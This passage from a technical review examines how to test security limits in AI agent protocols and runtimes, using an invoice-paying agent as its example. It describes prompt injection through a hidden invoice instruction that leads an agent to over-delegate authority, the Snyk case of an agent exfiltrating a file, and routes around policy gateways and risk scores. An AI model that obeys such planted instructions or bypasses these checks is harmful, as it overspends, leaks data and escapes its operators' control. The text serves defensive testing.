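Sometimes the replay shows that the real software is not affected by a weakness found in the model. Zheng and colleagues found a weakness in the session layer of their MCP model, but in the real SDK the HTTP layer underneath compensated for it. The other nine MCP and A2A findings they tried did reproduce.

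For other findings, there is no behaviour to replay. If a protocol has no field for a delegation limit, for example, a tester can only inspect the code and confirm that the limit is missing. The June paper marks this evidence separately from observed behaviour. AgentConform can also run its adapters against a simulated server, which is convenient for repeated automatic checks but provides no evidence about a real server.

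A replay may also succeed without causing actual harm. In tests on three official MCP reference servers, all 11 malicious text patterns came through unchanged. A server that fetches web pages is supposed to return their text, so this mainly shows that nothing filtered it. It doesn't show whether a language model would obey the hidden instructions.

### What the two papers found

The papers cover MCP, A2A and three less common agent protocols.

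| | Zheng and Zhang, March | Zheng and colleagues, June |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols × principles checked | 5 × 11 | 5 × 11 |
| Specification-level findings | 33 | 35 |
| Implementation tests | 42 | 80 |
| Models of joined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Composition rules broken | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |
| MCP version cited | 2024-11-05 | 2025-11-25 |

The March preprint calls its 33 findings "violations", but it doesn't include the matrix and withholds most details until the affected developers have had time to respond. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 33 break a MUST requirement.

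The June paper does print a matrix, in which 35 of the 55 cells are findings, 10 are passes, and 10 are inapplicable or unchecked, so 78% of the checked cells failed. The paper counts 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed in software, but this figure is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent about ACP-Client, a protocol that connects code editors to coding agents. The matrix marks all six ACP-Client findings as specification-only, while the paper's summary of its tests lists five of them as confirmed.

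Neither paper covers the current version of MCP, and the A2A tests in June used a 0.3-series SDK. Zheng and Zhang describe their results as evidence about particular versions. The June paper states that its figures are not estimates of how common the problems are.

The models are also small. The March models have two or three agents and two capabilities, and the June paper's A2A model has four agents. A counterexample from a small model is still valid, but a result with no counterexample covers only systems of that size. For example, breaking the invoice agent's depth limit takes four agents, one at each of depths 0, 1 and 2 and a forbidden one at depth 3, so a model with three agents could never show a breach.

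The June searches also stop after 12 operations. The counterexample for the 60-minute limit takes 62 steps, of which 60 are clock ticks. If ticks counted towards the cap, the search would stop long before the clock reached 60 minutes. A modeller who noticed this could advance the clock 20 minutes at a time, which would shorten the sequence to five steps.

### Failures between two protocols

AgentRFC's last principle, composition safety, requires that a security property that holds in each of two protocols still holds when software joins them. Such software is called a bridge. The invoice runtime is a bridge if it collects documents through MCP and passes work to other companies' agents through A2A.

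In general terms, the failure that Zheng and Zhang put at the centre of their paper would go like this for the invoice agent:

1. A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice. The agent retrieves the invoice through MCP, and nothing removes the instruction.
2. The bridge uses the text of the invoice to write a task for another agent.
3. Because of the hidden instruction, the bridge delegates more authority than the receiving agent's original grant allows. A2A has no rule against this.
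4. MCP's log shows an ordinary retrieval and A2A's log shows an ordinary task. Neither records that one led to the other.

Zheng and Zhang write that analysing one protocol at a time could not detect any of their 20 composition failures. This is true of the complete path here, but each weakness is visible in its own protocol, and a delegation limit in A2A could stop the attack at step 3. Their consent bypass is a better example of the principle. One protocol requires the user's consent for a sensitive operation and another has no consent step, so if a bridge sends the operation through the second protocol, the user is not asked, even though both protocols work as designed.

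The evidence for the MCP-to-A2A path comes only from formal models. Zheng and colleagues ran composition tests on software only for chained MCP servers and for MCP joined to ACP-Client. Their models also include "the hidden instruction takes effect" as a possible step, with no estimate of how often a language model would follow the instruction. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal or replayed evidence from its own controlled experiment with live models.

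The evidence is stronger for a simpler combination, in which one agent uses several MCP servers. Zheng and colleagues take their main example from a case that the security company Snyk reported. An agent fetched a web page through one server, followed a hidden instruction on the page to read a local file through a second, and then sent the file's contents out through the first. Each call was valid, so testing either server alone would have missed the attack.

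The high failure rates for composition are less informative than they seem. One of the March rules requires that a gap in one protocol not correlate with state changes in the other. A bridge exists to carry information between protocols, so even a harmless design could fail a rule this strict. The rate also depends on which rules are chosen. The five pairings from March reappear in the June paper with the same 20 failures, but out of 29 rules instead of 21. The rate falls from 95% to 69%, apparently because the June paper adds checks that the models pass.

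One response is to build the limit into the credentials. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a new agent protocol, adopts the composition principle and uses credentials whose scope can only shrink at each delegation. A receiving agent could then reject the excess authority in step 3 by checking the credential, regardless of what the bridge had read. *InterSAGE* presents these credentials as a complement to AgentRFC, closing the gaps that AgentRFC finds.

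Until such a mechanism exists, it's unclear who should stop step 3. Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records of who is responsible for a control and whether the SDK enforces it, and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns the responsibility but the SDK has no mechanism for the control. Security at the bridge is not the responsibility of any protocol they examined.

### Who checks the expiry?

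*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) proposes a matrix that would expose a missing owner before anyone builds a model. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It has no formal standing there and expires on 18 February 2027 unless Bu renews it. It is also changing quickly, with 12 classes of claim in the July version and 14 in the August version.

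Each security claim gets its own row in the matrix. The row lists what carries the claim, who verifies it, what else it is tied to, how fresh it must be, what happens if the check fails, and what the next component may rely on if it passes. This keeps one piece of evidence from being accepted in place of another. For example, a company's identifier doesn't prove which agent is acting, and a log entry doesn't prove that anyone approved the action it records.

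Bu would call the invoice agent's authority a standing grant, meaning advance permission for a class of future actions. Bu gives no row for a 60-minute limit, but one could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent's expiry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 60 minutes after the grant, the runtime refuses every new call by the agent or its sub-agents. |
| Carrier | A signed grant that gives the expiry as a clock time. Each sub-agent's grant has the same time or an earlier one. |
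| Verifier | The gateway in front of the accounts system. |
| Verification rule | The signature is valid, and the call arrives before the expiry time by the gateway's clock. |
| Binding | The grant names this agent, this task and this accounts system. |
| Freshness | The gateway checks on every call that the grant is unexpired and that the company hasn't withdrawn it. Each call has a number that works only once. |
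| Failure behaviour | The gateway refuses the call and logs the reason if the grant is missing, expired or unreadable, or if the clock or withdrawal list is unavailable. |
| Accepted result | "The grant was in force when this call arrived." This doesn't establish that the payment is within budget or that the invoice is genuine. |
| Dependencies | A correct clock and an up-to-date list of withdrawn grants. |
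| Evidence | None until somebody runs the tests. |

Whoever fills in the row has to decide things the original claim left open, such as whose clock counts and what happens when it stops. The freshness entry covers two problems that Bu treats separately. Wire freshness prevents someone from copying a valid message and resending it, while status freshness establishes that the authority is still current. A grant can have a genuine signature and 40 minutes left to run even though the company withdrew it five minutes ago.

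Bu also separates the result of a check from the decision that follows. If the gateway's clock has failed, it can't determine whether the grant has expired, and the result is "indeterminate". The decision to refuse comes from the row above, which requires the gateway to fail closed, meaning that it refuses an action when the check that should decide on it is missing or broken. Without that entry, one developer might refuse the payment and another might treat the problem as a temporary fault and let it through.

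Most fields suggest a negative test. The tester could try:

- a payment at minute 61 by a sub-agent that started at minute 59,
- a grant with no expiry time,
- a grant whose expiry time someone has changed after signing,
- a valid grant that belongs to another agent,
- a grant that the company has withdrawn, and
- a payment while the gateway's clock is off.

As with the earlier tests, a permitted payment should go through shortly before each of these.

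Bu's rules count a security row as implemented only if the software completes a successful exchange and also rejects a bad case for the same property. The draft shows why with a trial on demonstration code for IACP, another proposed agent protocol, using 22 test vectors, which are fixed inputs with a known correct outcome. The code behaved correctly on nine and incorrectly on 13. Among other faults, it accepted invalid signatures, altered encrypted data and messages from an unexpected sender. A demonstration with only valid messages would have missed those three faults. Bu limits the result to the exact version tested and the paths that the vectors exercised.

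Even a correct row may not cover everything the agent can do. One of Bu's negative cases is an agent that presents a valid, narrow delegation but can reach the same resource with other credentials. Suppose the invoice runtime also holds a permanent key to the payment service for overnight batches. At minute 61 the gateway refuses the agent's expired grant, as the row requires, but the agent pays the invoice with the permanent key. To catch this, the tester has to list every credential and route the runtime can use to pay, and try each one after the hour is up.

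## Does the runtime enforce the policy it claims to enforce?

The permanent payment key in the last example defeats the 60-minute limit because the payment doesn't go through the gateway, so the company would lose the money even if the gateway's check were perfect.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed an early form of this problem: the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though one of them might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to reach protected data against a policy. The monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify that it works. An agent runtime needs the same protection because an agent that reads an invoice containing malicious instructions may act like a hostile user.

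Anderson doubted that attacks on a finished system could establish its security. "Tiger teams" had tried to break into the systems of the day, and every known attempt had succeeded. He wrote that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. Tests can therefore refute a claim of enforcement more easily than they can confirm it. But the three requirements suggest some tests that catch ordinary faults.

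### Five tests for the invoice runtime

The first test attempts a forbidden payment by each route on the list described earlier. Besides the overnight batch job, the list might include the MCP payment tool, a sub-agent's copy of that tool, an automatic retry, and a shell or browser tool that could contact the service directly. Each attempt should result in a refusal in the gateway's log and no payment in the ledger.

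The runtime should also make the same decision when it gets the same request. The policy version, the clock and the money already spent have to stay constant during this test, because the runtime should allow a $40 payment at the start of the hour but refuse it once the agent has spent $480. It helps to write the same request in several ways, for example with "40" and "40.00", or with the fields in a different order. If the runtime refuses one version and allows another, an attacker can get around the rule. A runtime that allows everything would pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the decisions are correct.

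Next, the tester breaks the policy engine, the component that decides on each request, for example by stopping it, corrupting its policy file or making one of its rules crash. The runtime should refuse payments each time and accept permitted ones again after the engine recovers. The tester also slows the engine down, a problem that is easier to overlook. The runtime fails this test if it waits two seconds for a decision and then lets the payment through without one.

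Some policies let a person approve an action that the agent can't take alone, and the approval should cover exactly the action that the runtime executes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, propose a way to check this in a gateway between agents and business software. Before execution, the gateway computes

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

where *t* is the tool, *x* is the content of the request and *I*(*t*, *x*) summarises what the action would do. *C* writes all three in a standard format, which removes harmless differences such as the order of fields. *H* is a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if its input changes. If the agent gets approval to pay $400 and then asks to pay $401, the codes differ and the gateway refuses.

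The accounts system can also change between approval and execution. If someone edits the supplier's bank details during that time, the agent's request stays the same, so the first hash may not reveal the change. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an optional second hash, computed from the records that the action depends on. The gateway recomputes this hash just before execution and refuses the action if it has changed. A tester needs one case that alters the request after approval and another that alters the records.

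The fifth test checks whether the runtime's log matches what happened by comparing it with the tester's own record of attempts and the payment service's ledger. The ledger doesn't show refused payments, and the log may lack payments that bypassed the check.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes signed receipts that would make such a log more useful. Each receipt records the action, the decision and the exact version of every policy behind it, so that an auditor can later repeat the decision and see whether it was right. However, an action that avoided the check has no receipt. The framework assumes that every check takes place before the action, which is what the tester of the invoice runtime wants to find out.

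### Policies that a monitor can't enforce

Even a flawless reference monitor can enforce only some policies, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered mechanisms that observe one execution of a program, step by step, and stop it if the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, not about what will happen later or what would have happened in a different execution.

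This means that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions. Let OK(σ) mean that an execution σ is acceptable.

1. Each execution is acceptable or unacceptable on its own, whatever happens in the others. The policy has the form ∀σ: OK(σ).
2. Later steps can't repair a violation. If a partial execution τ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: ¬OK(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬OK(τσ).
3. A violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If ¬OK(σ), there is some *i* for which the first *i* steps of σ are already unacceptable.

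A policy that meets all three is a safety property, roughly one that forbids some identifiable bad event. The four claims about the invoice agent are safety properties. For the $500 limit, the bad event is the payment that takes the total past $500, and the monitor needs to store only the running total.

A company might reasonably want other policies that fail one of the conditions:

- *A manager approves every payment, before or afterwards.* This fails the second condition because a later approval would repair the violation. The monitor can't know whether that approval will come. Requiring approval first solves the problem.
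- *The agent eventually pays every valid invoice.* This fails the third condition, since the agent could always pay tomorrow. A 48-hour deadline would turn it into a safety property, but a gateway still couldn't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop the clock. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no monitor of this kind.
- *Messages to one supplier reveal nothing about another supplier's prices.* This fails the first condition. Whether a message reveals a price depends on what the agent would have written if the price had been different.

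To test the last policy, the tester needs to compare runs that differ only in the hidden price. A language model's wording often varies between identical runs, so the tester would need many runs at each price to tell whether a difference in messages comes from a leak or from ordinary variation.

A runtime can still reduce such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The invoice runtime could similarly block all messages to suppliers once the agent has opened a competitor's invoice, but this would also block many harmless messages. A runtime that blocks everything satisfies every safety property, so tests of enforcement also have to count wrongful refusals.

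### What Microsoft's conformance suite can observe

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against a policy. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels, each of which includes the level below.

| Level | Test files, in total | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Policy decisions and the audit log |
| Standard | 6 | Agent identity, delegation, MCP tool calls and adapters for agent frameworks |
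| Advanced | 9 | Isolated execution, signing keys held in hardware, and limits on decision time |

Each test is labelled with the specification section it covers, so a developer can trace a failure to a rule. The six Baseline rules, B-1 to B-6, correspond fairly closely to the tests above, but no rule ties an approval to the exact action.

| Rule | Requirement | What a test can observe | What a pass leaves open |
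|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 | The runtime intercepts every tool call before execution, and no bypass exists. | Calls by the tested routes reach the policy engine first. | Any route the tests don't try |
| B-2 | The same input under the same policy gets the same decision. | Repeated requests get the same answer. | Whether the answer is right |
| B-3 | Every decision is one of five: allow, deny, modify, step up or defer. | The engine returns one of the five. | Whether the runtime obeys it |
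| B-4 | Each log record contains a hash of the previous one. | Changing an old record breaks the chain. | Actions that never reached the log |
| B-5 | An error in the policy engine leads to a denial and a log entry. | A deliberate error produces both. | Other failures, such as an engine that hangs |
| B-6 | A lower-level policy can't loosen a denial set above it. | The denial survives when the policies merge. | A denial that the higher policy should contain but doesn't |

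No finite test suite can fully establish B-1. A bypass is usually a route the developers didn't think of, so they probably haven't written a test for it. The earlier calculation for random failures doesn't help much, because an attacker searches for the bypass deliberately.

Closing off the other routes gives better evidence. If only the gateway holds a key to the payment service, and the network blocks every other connection from the runtime to that service, the tester has two things to check instead of an open-ended list. The company can also compare the payment ledger with the gateway's log every day. A payment without a log entry would reveal a bypass, but only after the payment had been made.

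AGT gives less attention to the other two requirements of a reference monitor. Baseline protects old log records and inherited denials, but it has no rule against tampering with the policy engine. None of the 17 rules across the three levels limits how much code a reviewer would have to verify. An Advanced rule requires slow policy decisions to trigger a "circuit breaker", but Microsoft doesn't specify in its summary whether the runtime then refuses actions or skips the check. Skipping the check would defeat the purpose of B-5.

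As with the MCP suite, a pass may not apply to the software a buyer runs. The published commands install Microsoft's Python packages and run test files stored alongside them. The page also lists implementations from other organisations, such as Dayos, but the commands don't show how the files would test those.

Some of the labels had less listed support than their levels require. On 21 June 2026, the page listed Microsoft's TypeScript version as Standard with tests for three specifications, and its .NET version as Standard with tests for two. The Standard level includes six test files, and neither entry listed the audit specification, which is required even at Baseline. The table may have been incomplete, and Microsoft may have corrected it since, so a buyer should check the current page and ask for the test run itself.

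A smaller mismatch is that the suite has only nine test files, although Microsoft describes one per specification and the rules cite ten specifications. No file is named after the wire protocol, which requires signed messages and replay detection, but one of the other files may cover it.

### Testing a live gateway without moving money

OpenPort's test runner can examine a deployment from outside. A tester gives it an address and an agent's credentials, and it sends HTTP requests and checks the replies. It doesn't need the gateway's source code or database, so the invoice company could run it against the system it actually uses.

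Negative tests on a live payment system are risky because a failed one may move real money. OpenPort reduces this risk by turning write requests into drafts, unless the operator has allowed automatic execution for a limited time. A tester can ask the gateway to delete a transaction and check that a draft appears. A correct gateway deletes nothing until a person approves the draft. A test account is still wise because a faulty gateway might execute the request anyway. The tester also needs one to check what happens after approval.

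A common mistake in negative testing is to count any refusal as a pass, and the gateway's refusal codes help testers avoid it. OpenPort runs its checks in a fixed order: credential, network address, rate limit, permission to use the tool, then finer policy rules. The gateway returns the code for the first check that fails. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details, but the test credential has expired. A test that looks only for a refusal would pass, but the code shows that the gateway rejected the credential and never reached the rule about bank details.

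So far, the published results cover only part of this design. At version 0.1.0, OpenPort passed its core conformance checks and 20 unit tests, and 80 malformed requests caused no server errors. The conformance run tested OpenPort's own reference software locally, not a remote deployment. Zhu and colleagues list nine representative properties and mark five as covered, one as partly covered and three as future work: the second hash for changed records, protection against executing one request twice, and a complete audit log.

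The evidence for the approval check is also incomplete. The property marked as covered is that the gateway *produces* the first hash. The unit tests check three refusal codes, but not the one for a mismatched hash, so it is unclear whether the software would refuse the $401 payment.

An HTTP test also examines only the gateway, and OpenPort assumes that agents have no other route to the business software behind it.

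### Proposed metrics and measured results

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, try to measure how well a runtime enforces its policy. Their "policy algebra" combines policies from several sources. An agent gets only the tools that every policy allows and the smallest of the budgets, and every policy's approval and logging requirements apply. They prove that the combined policy is never looser than any of its parts, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the runtime always consults the policy.

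One of the metrics Tripathi and colleagues propose, design coverage, is the share of known threats for which the runtime has at least one control. A control counts whether it blocks the threat, monitors it or only records it. A runtime that logged every forbidden payment and stopped none could therefore score 100%. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that coverage isn't proof of security.

Their measurements are more informative. They ran 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke the policy, and compared their runtime with a simpler one that checks the user's role and a list of allowed tools. An "intervention" is any decision other than an immediate, unrestricted "allow".

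| Measurement | Role and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on forbidden actions | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Interventions on permitted actions | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Events with every required log field | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Runs that used up their budget and produced nothing, among all that used it up | 18 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
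| Median time per decision | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The 94.8% counts all interventions, not just denials. Of the 798 interventions, 619 were denials, 121 sent the action to a person for approval, and 58 redirected the agent to save some usable output before its budget ran out. The runtime itself denied 73.5% of the forbidden actions (619/842). Whether the 121 actions sent for approval went ahead depends on the people who reviewed them.

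The paper's sample code adds to the confusion by counting only denials as interventions. One tester could report 94.8% using the formula and another 73.5% using the code, both from the same 1,936 results.

The runtime's intervention rate also varied widely between kinds of attack. It intervened in all 104 attempts to gain authority through a sub-agent, but in only 34 of 43 (79.1%) attempts to escape the sandbox or reach the network. An agent that escapes the sandbox may be able to avoid the policy check from then on, so these nine misses could matter more than most of the others.

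Tripathi and colleagues trace the misses mainly to wrong information about the action. They separate this from faults in the decision itself:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong facts) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | correct facts)

Suppose somebody has labelled one of the invoice agent's tools as read-only when it can also change bank details. The policy engine applies its rule correctly and allows the call. A test that supplies its own correct labels would miss this fault, so the tester has to use the labels in the live configuration.

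The log figure has a similar gap because it is the share of *recorded* events that have all their required fields. An action that bypasses the runtime creates no event, so it can't lower the score. Tripathi and colleagues also designed the workload themselves and report no repeated runs, so the figures are better evidence about that workload than about what another company would see.

### An example with 200 actions

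Suppose the invoice company tests two runtimes, A and B, with the same 200 actions. Its policy permits 150 of them and forbids 50. The tester knows the right decision for each action and checks the outcome in the ledger and the accounts system.

Runtime A allows all 150 permitted actions, but it also lets through ten forbidden payments. These take an unchecked route, so they aren't in the log. Runtime B blocks all 50 forbidden actions, but it also refuses ten permitted payments and fails to log ten harmless invoice lookups.

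| Measurement | Runtime A | Runtime B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 10/50 = 20% | 0/50 = 0% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0/150 = 0% | 10/150 = 6.7% |
| Log completeness | 190/200 = 95% | 190/200 = 95% |
| Correct decisions overall | 190/200 = 95% | 190/200 = 95% |

Both runtimes score 95% for correct decisions and 95% for logging, so any average of the two scores is also 95%. But most companies would much prefer B, which caused some delay and left a few gaps in the log, to A, which made ten forbidden payments and logged none of them.

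The combined score also depends on the share of test actions that are forbidden. In ordinary use, that share might be 1%. Out of 1,000 actions, A would then allow two of the ten forbidden ones and score 99.8%, while B would wrongly refuse 66 of the 990 permitted ones and score 93.4%. A runtime with no checks at all would score 99%. The rates in the first two rows of the table don't depend on this share, as long as the actions of each kind stay similar.

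B's perfect result on violations is based on only 50 attempts, so by the earlier 3/*n* rule it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. If B had held some of the payments for approval instead of refusing them, the company would need to count those separately and record what the approvers decided.

The company should set its requirements before it sees any results. It could, for example, accept a wrongful refusal rate of up to 5% but reject any runtime that executes a forbidden payment or makes a payment without a log entry. Under those rules, A fails twice. B fails only on wrongful refusals, and its developers can look up the ten refused payments to find out which rule stopped them.

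## Do limits on spending, rate and reach hold under attack?

The tester in the last example could have sent all 200 actions one at a time. A runtime that decides each one correctly may still let the agent exceed its spending limit when two payments arrive at the same moment, or when the runtime restarts and loses the record of what the agent has already spent. An attacker can try to cause either situation.

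### What the runtime has to remember

A runtime can enforce a list of permitted tools or network destinations using only the list and the current request. A time limit also requires a clock. Limits on spending and on calls per minute are harder to enforce because every copy of the runtime has to share one running total, and that total must survive a crash.

A boundary-value test tries values just inside and just outside a limit, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "at most". A concurrency test runs several actions at once, and a failure-recovery test breaks something and checks whether the limit still holds. The table applies these tests to the invoice agent, with an added limit of ten calls per minute and a rule that it may connect only to the accounts system.

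| Limit | Boundary-value test | Concurrency test | Failure-recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: $500 in total | With $499.99 spent, a payment of one cent succeeds and the next one fails. | Two $300 payments arrive together, and only one reaches the ledger. | The runtime crashes after sending a payment but before recording it. After the restart, the payment counts once. |
| Calls: 10 per minute | The tenth call succeeds and the eleventh fails. | Twenty calls arrive through two copies of the gateway, and ten succeed. | The gateway restarts after ten calls and still refuses the eleventh. |
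| Time: 60 minutes | A call just before the deadline succeeds, and a call exactly at the deadline fails. | Calls arrive on both sides of the deadline while the gateway is busy, and it judges each by its arrival time. | The runtime restarts at minute 50, and the authority still ends at minute 60. |
| Tools: read, pay, create sub-agents | A permitted tool works, and a tool with a nearly identical name doesn't. | The company withdraws the payment tool during a burst of calls, and every later call fails. | The tool list fails to load, and the runtime refuses all calls. |
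| Network: the accounts system only | The permitted address works, and another port on the same machine doesn't. | The permitted name starts to point to another machine between the check and the connection, and the connection fails. | The network filter crashes, and traffic stops. |

A limit of "ten calls per minute" needs a more exact definition before anyone can test it. If the counter resets at the start of each clock minute, an agent can make 20 calls in about a second, ten at 12:00:59 and ten at 12:01:00, without breaking the rule as programmed. A rolling limit, which counts the calls in the previous 60 seconds, would stop the second ten.

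A limit on destinations doesn't control what the agent sends to them. In the Snyk case described earlier, the agent leaked a file through the same server it had used to fetch a web page. The invoice agent could similarly copy one supplier's prices into a note that another supplier can read, without leaving the accounts system.

### Two payments of $300

Suppose the invoice agent has its full $500 and requests two $300 payments, A and B, at the same moment. The runtime reads the balance, compares it with the payment, pays, and then writes the new balance. The steps could happen in this order:

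1. The runtime reads the balance for A and finds $500.
2. It reads the balance for B and also finds $500.
3. It approves A, because $300 is less than $500.
4. It approves B for the same reason.
5. It pays A and records a balance of $500 − $300 = $200.
6. It pays B and records a balance of $500 − $300 = $200.

The agent has now spent $600, but the runtime's record shows $200 left. The agent could spend that too, for a total of $800. The log wouldn't look suspicious at first glance, because each entry shows a $300 payment against a $500 balance.

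To prevent this, the runtime can reserve the money before it pays. The check and the reservation have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. In a database, one instruction can do both:

`UPDATE budget SET reserved = reserved + 300 WHERE spent + reserved + 300 <= 500`

For A, the sum is 0 + 0 + 300, so the database reserves $300. For B, the sum is 0 + 300 + 300 = 600, so the database changes nothing and the runtime refuses the payment. Once A goes through, the runtime moves its $300 from "reserved" to "spent", again in one atomic step. If the payment service declines A, the runtime releases the money. Spent and reserved money together never exceed $500.

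Reservations create a new problem if the runtime crashes. Suppose it restarts with $300 reserved for A and no record of whether the payment went through. If it releases the money and A did go through, the agent can spend another $500. The safer design gives each reservation an identifier, which the runtime sends with the payment. After a restart, the runtime looks up that identifier with the payment service and keeps the money reserved until it gets a response. The payment service must also treat requests with the same identifier as one payment. A tester should crash the runtime before the reservation, after it, after the payment and after the final record, then compare the budget with the payment service's ledger each time.

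Sending two requests together is a weak test of the faulty version, because the gap between reading and writing may last less than a millisecond and both payments may miss it. The tester can widen the gap by adding a one-second pause after the balance check in a test copy of the runtime. The faulty version should then fail nearly every time, while the version with atomic reservations should still refuse one payment.

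### Admission decisions that depend on history

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, proposes a gateway that takes an agent's past behaviour into account. (The protocol is unrelated to ACP-Client, mentioned earlier.) The gateway first checks the agent's identity and its signed permission for the action. It then computes a risk score from 0 to 100:

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

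*B* depends on the kind of action and is 0 for reading data and 35 for a payment. *F_res* adds 0 for a public resource, 15 for a sensitive one and 45 for a restricted one. The next two terms cover the circumstances of the request, such as whether it comes outside office hours, and the agent's recent record. *F_anom* adds points for unusual patterns, such as many requests in a minute.

The gateway approves actions that score 39 or less, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses any that score higher. With no other risk factors, a payment scores 35 on a public resource, 50 on a sensitive one and 80 on a restricted one. An approved action gets a single-use token. After three refusals within ten minutes, the gateway temporarily blocks the agent entirely. The block lasted five minutes in Fernandez's tests.

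The score doesn't depend on the amount. In one demonstration, a $50 transfer to the user's savings scored 80, the same as a transfer of 9,999 to an attacker. A payment permission can set a maximum for each payment, but that doesn't limit the shared total, so the invoice runtime would still need to reserve funds.

To show why history matters, Fernandez sent 500 identical transfers, each scoring 35 on its own. A version with no memory approved all 500, which was certain in advance because it received zero for every query about past activity. The version with memory approved two, referred eight to a person and refused or blocked the other 490. A conventional policy engine can also enforce such a limit if other software gives it a correct count, as Fernandez later found with Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine. Keeping that count correct is hard when requests overlap.

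The figure of two approvals also depends on when requests are recorded. The test program recorded each request before scoring it, so when it scored the third request, the count of similar requests had already reached the threshold of three. Fernandez's specification requires scoring first, so a gateway that follows it would approve three transfers and send the fourth to a person. A tester who expected two approvals would therefore fail a correct implementation.

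Fernandez's design also assumes that two decisions never read the same old state, an assumption the $300 example violates. He lists this as a requirement for the database and acknowledges that weaker settings break it. One version he measured uses Redis, an in-memory database, and reads all the counts in one batch, computes the score, then writes the changes in a second batch. Unless something else locks the agent's record between the two batches, two simultaneous requests could read the same counts. For this version he published the speed, about 4,200 requests per second, so a buyer would need to run the concurrency test separately.

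### Tests that passed while the design was wrong

Fernandez found a fault in version 2.0 of the risk rules by using one agent for two unrelated jobs. The agent read public data 11 times in a minute, and the gateway approved every read. The agent then requested a transfer involving a sensitive resource. Such a request normally scores 50 and goes to a person, but this one scored 70 and the gateway refused it, because the rule against rapid requests had counted the harmless reads and added 20 points.

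Because of this fault, a supplier could block the invoice agent's payment to a competitor by getting the agent to look up a dozen public pages. Version 3.0 corrects this by keeping a separate count for each combination of agent, action and resource. In the same test, the transfer scored 50 again. Eleven repeated transfers to a single resource still led to a refusal, with a score of 85 in both versions.

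The protocol's tests were unlikely to catch this fault. Its 73 signed test vectors (22 that should succeed and 51 that should fail) cover areas such as signatures, delegation and the audit log, but none tests the risk rules. Another 65 vectors, which are unsigned, do test version 2.0 of those rules. Five tests send several requests in a row, but the longest sends only four, and the fault takes 12 to appear.

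More test vectors wouldn't necessarily have helped. If the expected answers come from the rules, the expected answer for that transfer under version 2.0 is a refusal, so a gateway that correctly follows the faulty rule passes. Finding the fault requires a statement of what the rule is meant to achieve, such as "reading public data must not affect payments".

The formal model had the same problem. The model checker TLC tested 11 invariants, one of which requires equal requests with equal histories to get equal scores. The faulty rule satisfies that invariant, because anyone who made the same 11 reads would get the same refusal. Fernandez has since written down the missing requirement, which he calls context isolation, but leaves model-checking it to future work.

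Version 3.0 doesn't fully meet that requirement either. Refusals still count across all of an agent's activities, and the temporary block also applies to all of them. In one test, three refused transfers raised an unrelated audit tool's score from 60 to 75 an hour later, so the gateway refused the tool instead of asking a person. Fernandez deliberately keeps this rule, arguing that past refusals are a useful warning.

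The correction also makes one attack easier. Suppose each supplier's account counts as a separate public resource, and an attacker wants the agent to make many small payments. Version 2.0 would start referring payments to a person for review at the twelfth request in a minute. Version 3.0 allows three payments to each account before review, so the agent could make 300 automatic payments across 100 accounts. Fernandez acknowledges that spreading requests in this way avoids an immediate refusal.

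Readers need to know which version a result describes:

| Published result | Risk rules it concerns |
|---|---|
| 2 of 500 transfers approved | 2.0, although 3.0 should give the same result for a single resource |
| Score rises from 50 to 70 after unrelated reads | 2.0 |
| Score stays at 50 after the same reads | 3.0 |
| 73 signed vectors | Neither version |
| 65 unsigned vectors | 2.0 |
| Model checking of 11 invariants | 2.0, without the terms for circumstances and recent record |
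| Two approvals per agent, however many agents take part | 3.0, with stricter thresholds than the default |

According to Fernandez's upgrade instructions, failing any of the 73 signed vectors indicates leftovers from version 2.0. But software that still used the old risk rules throughout could pass all 73.

Fernandez describes two-agent safety as "verified", which is too strong because the larger two-agent search did not finish. The model checker, TLC, visited 4,294,930,695 distinct states in 10.5 hours without finding a violation, then stopped because the disk was full, leaving some states unchecked. A smaller two-agent search did finish without a safety violation. With one agent, TLC completed its search of 3,147,864 distinct states and found no violation.

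A bigger concern is that the model differs from the published formula. The model's gateway refuses any agent that makes too many requests, whatever those requests score, but in the formula rapid and repeated requests add at most 35 points (20 + 15). An agent with no earlier refusals could read the same public data forever and score 35 each time, which is low enough for approval. The model's result that sustained abuse eventually ends doesn't apply to that agent.

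### Hostile instructions in tool data

The tests so far send requests directly to the runtime. An outside attacker usually has to get the agent to send them, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

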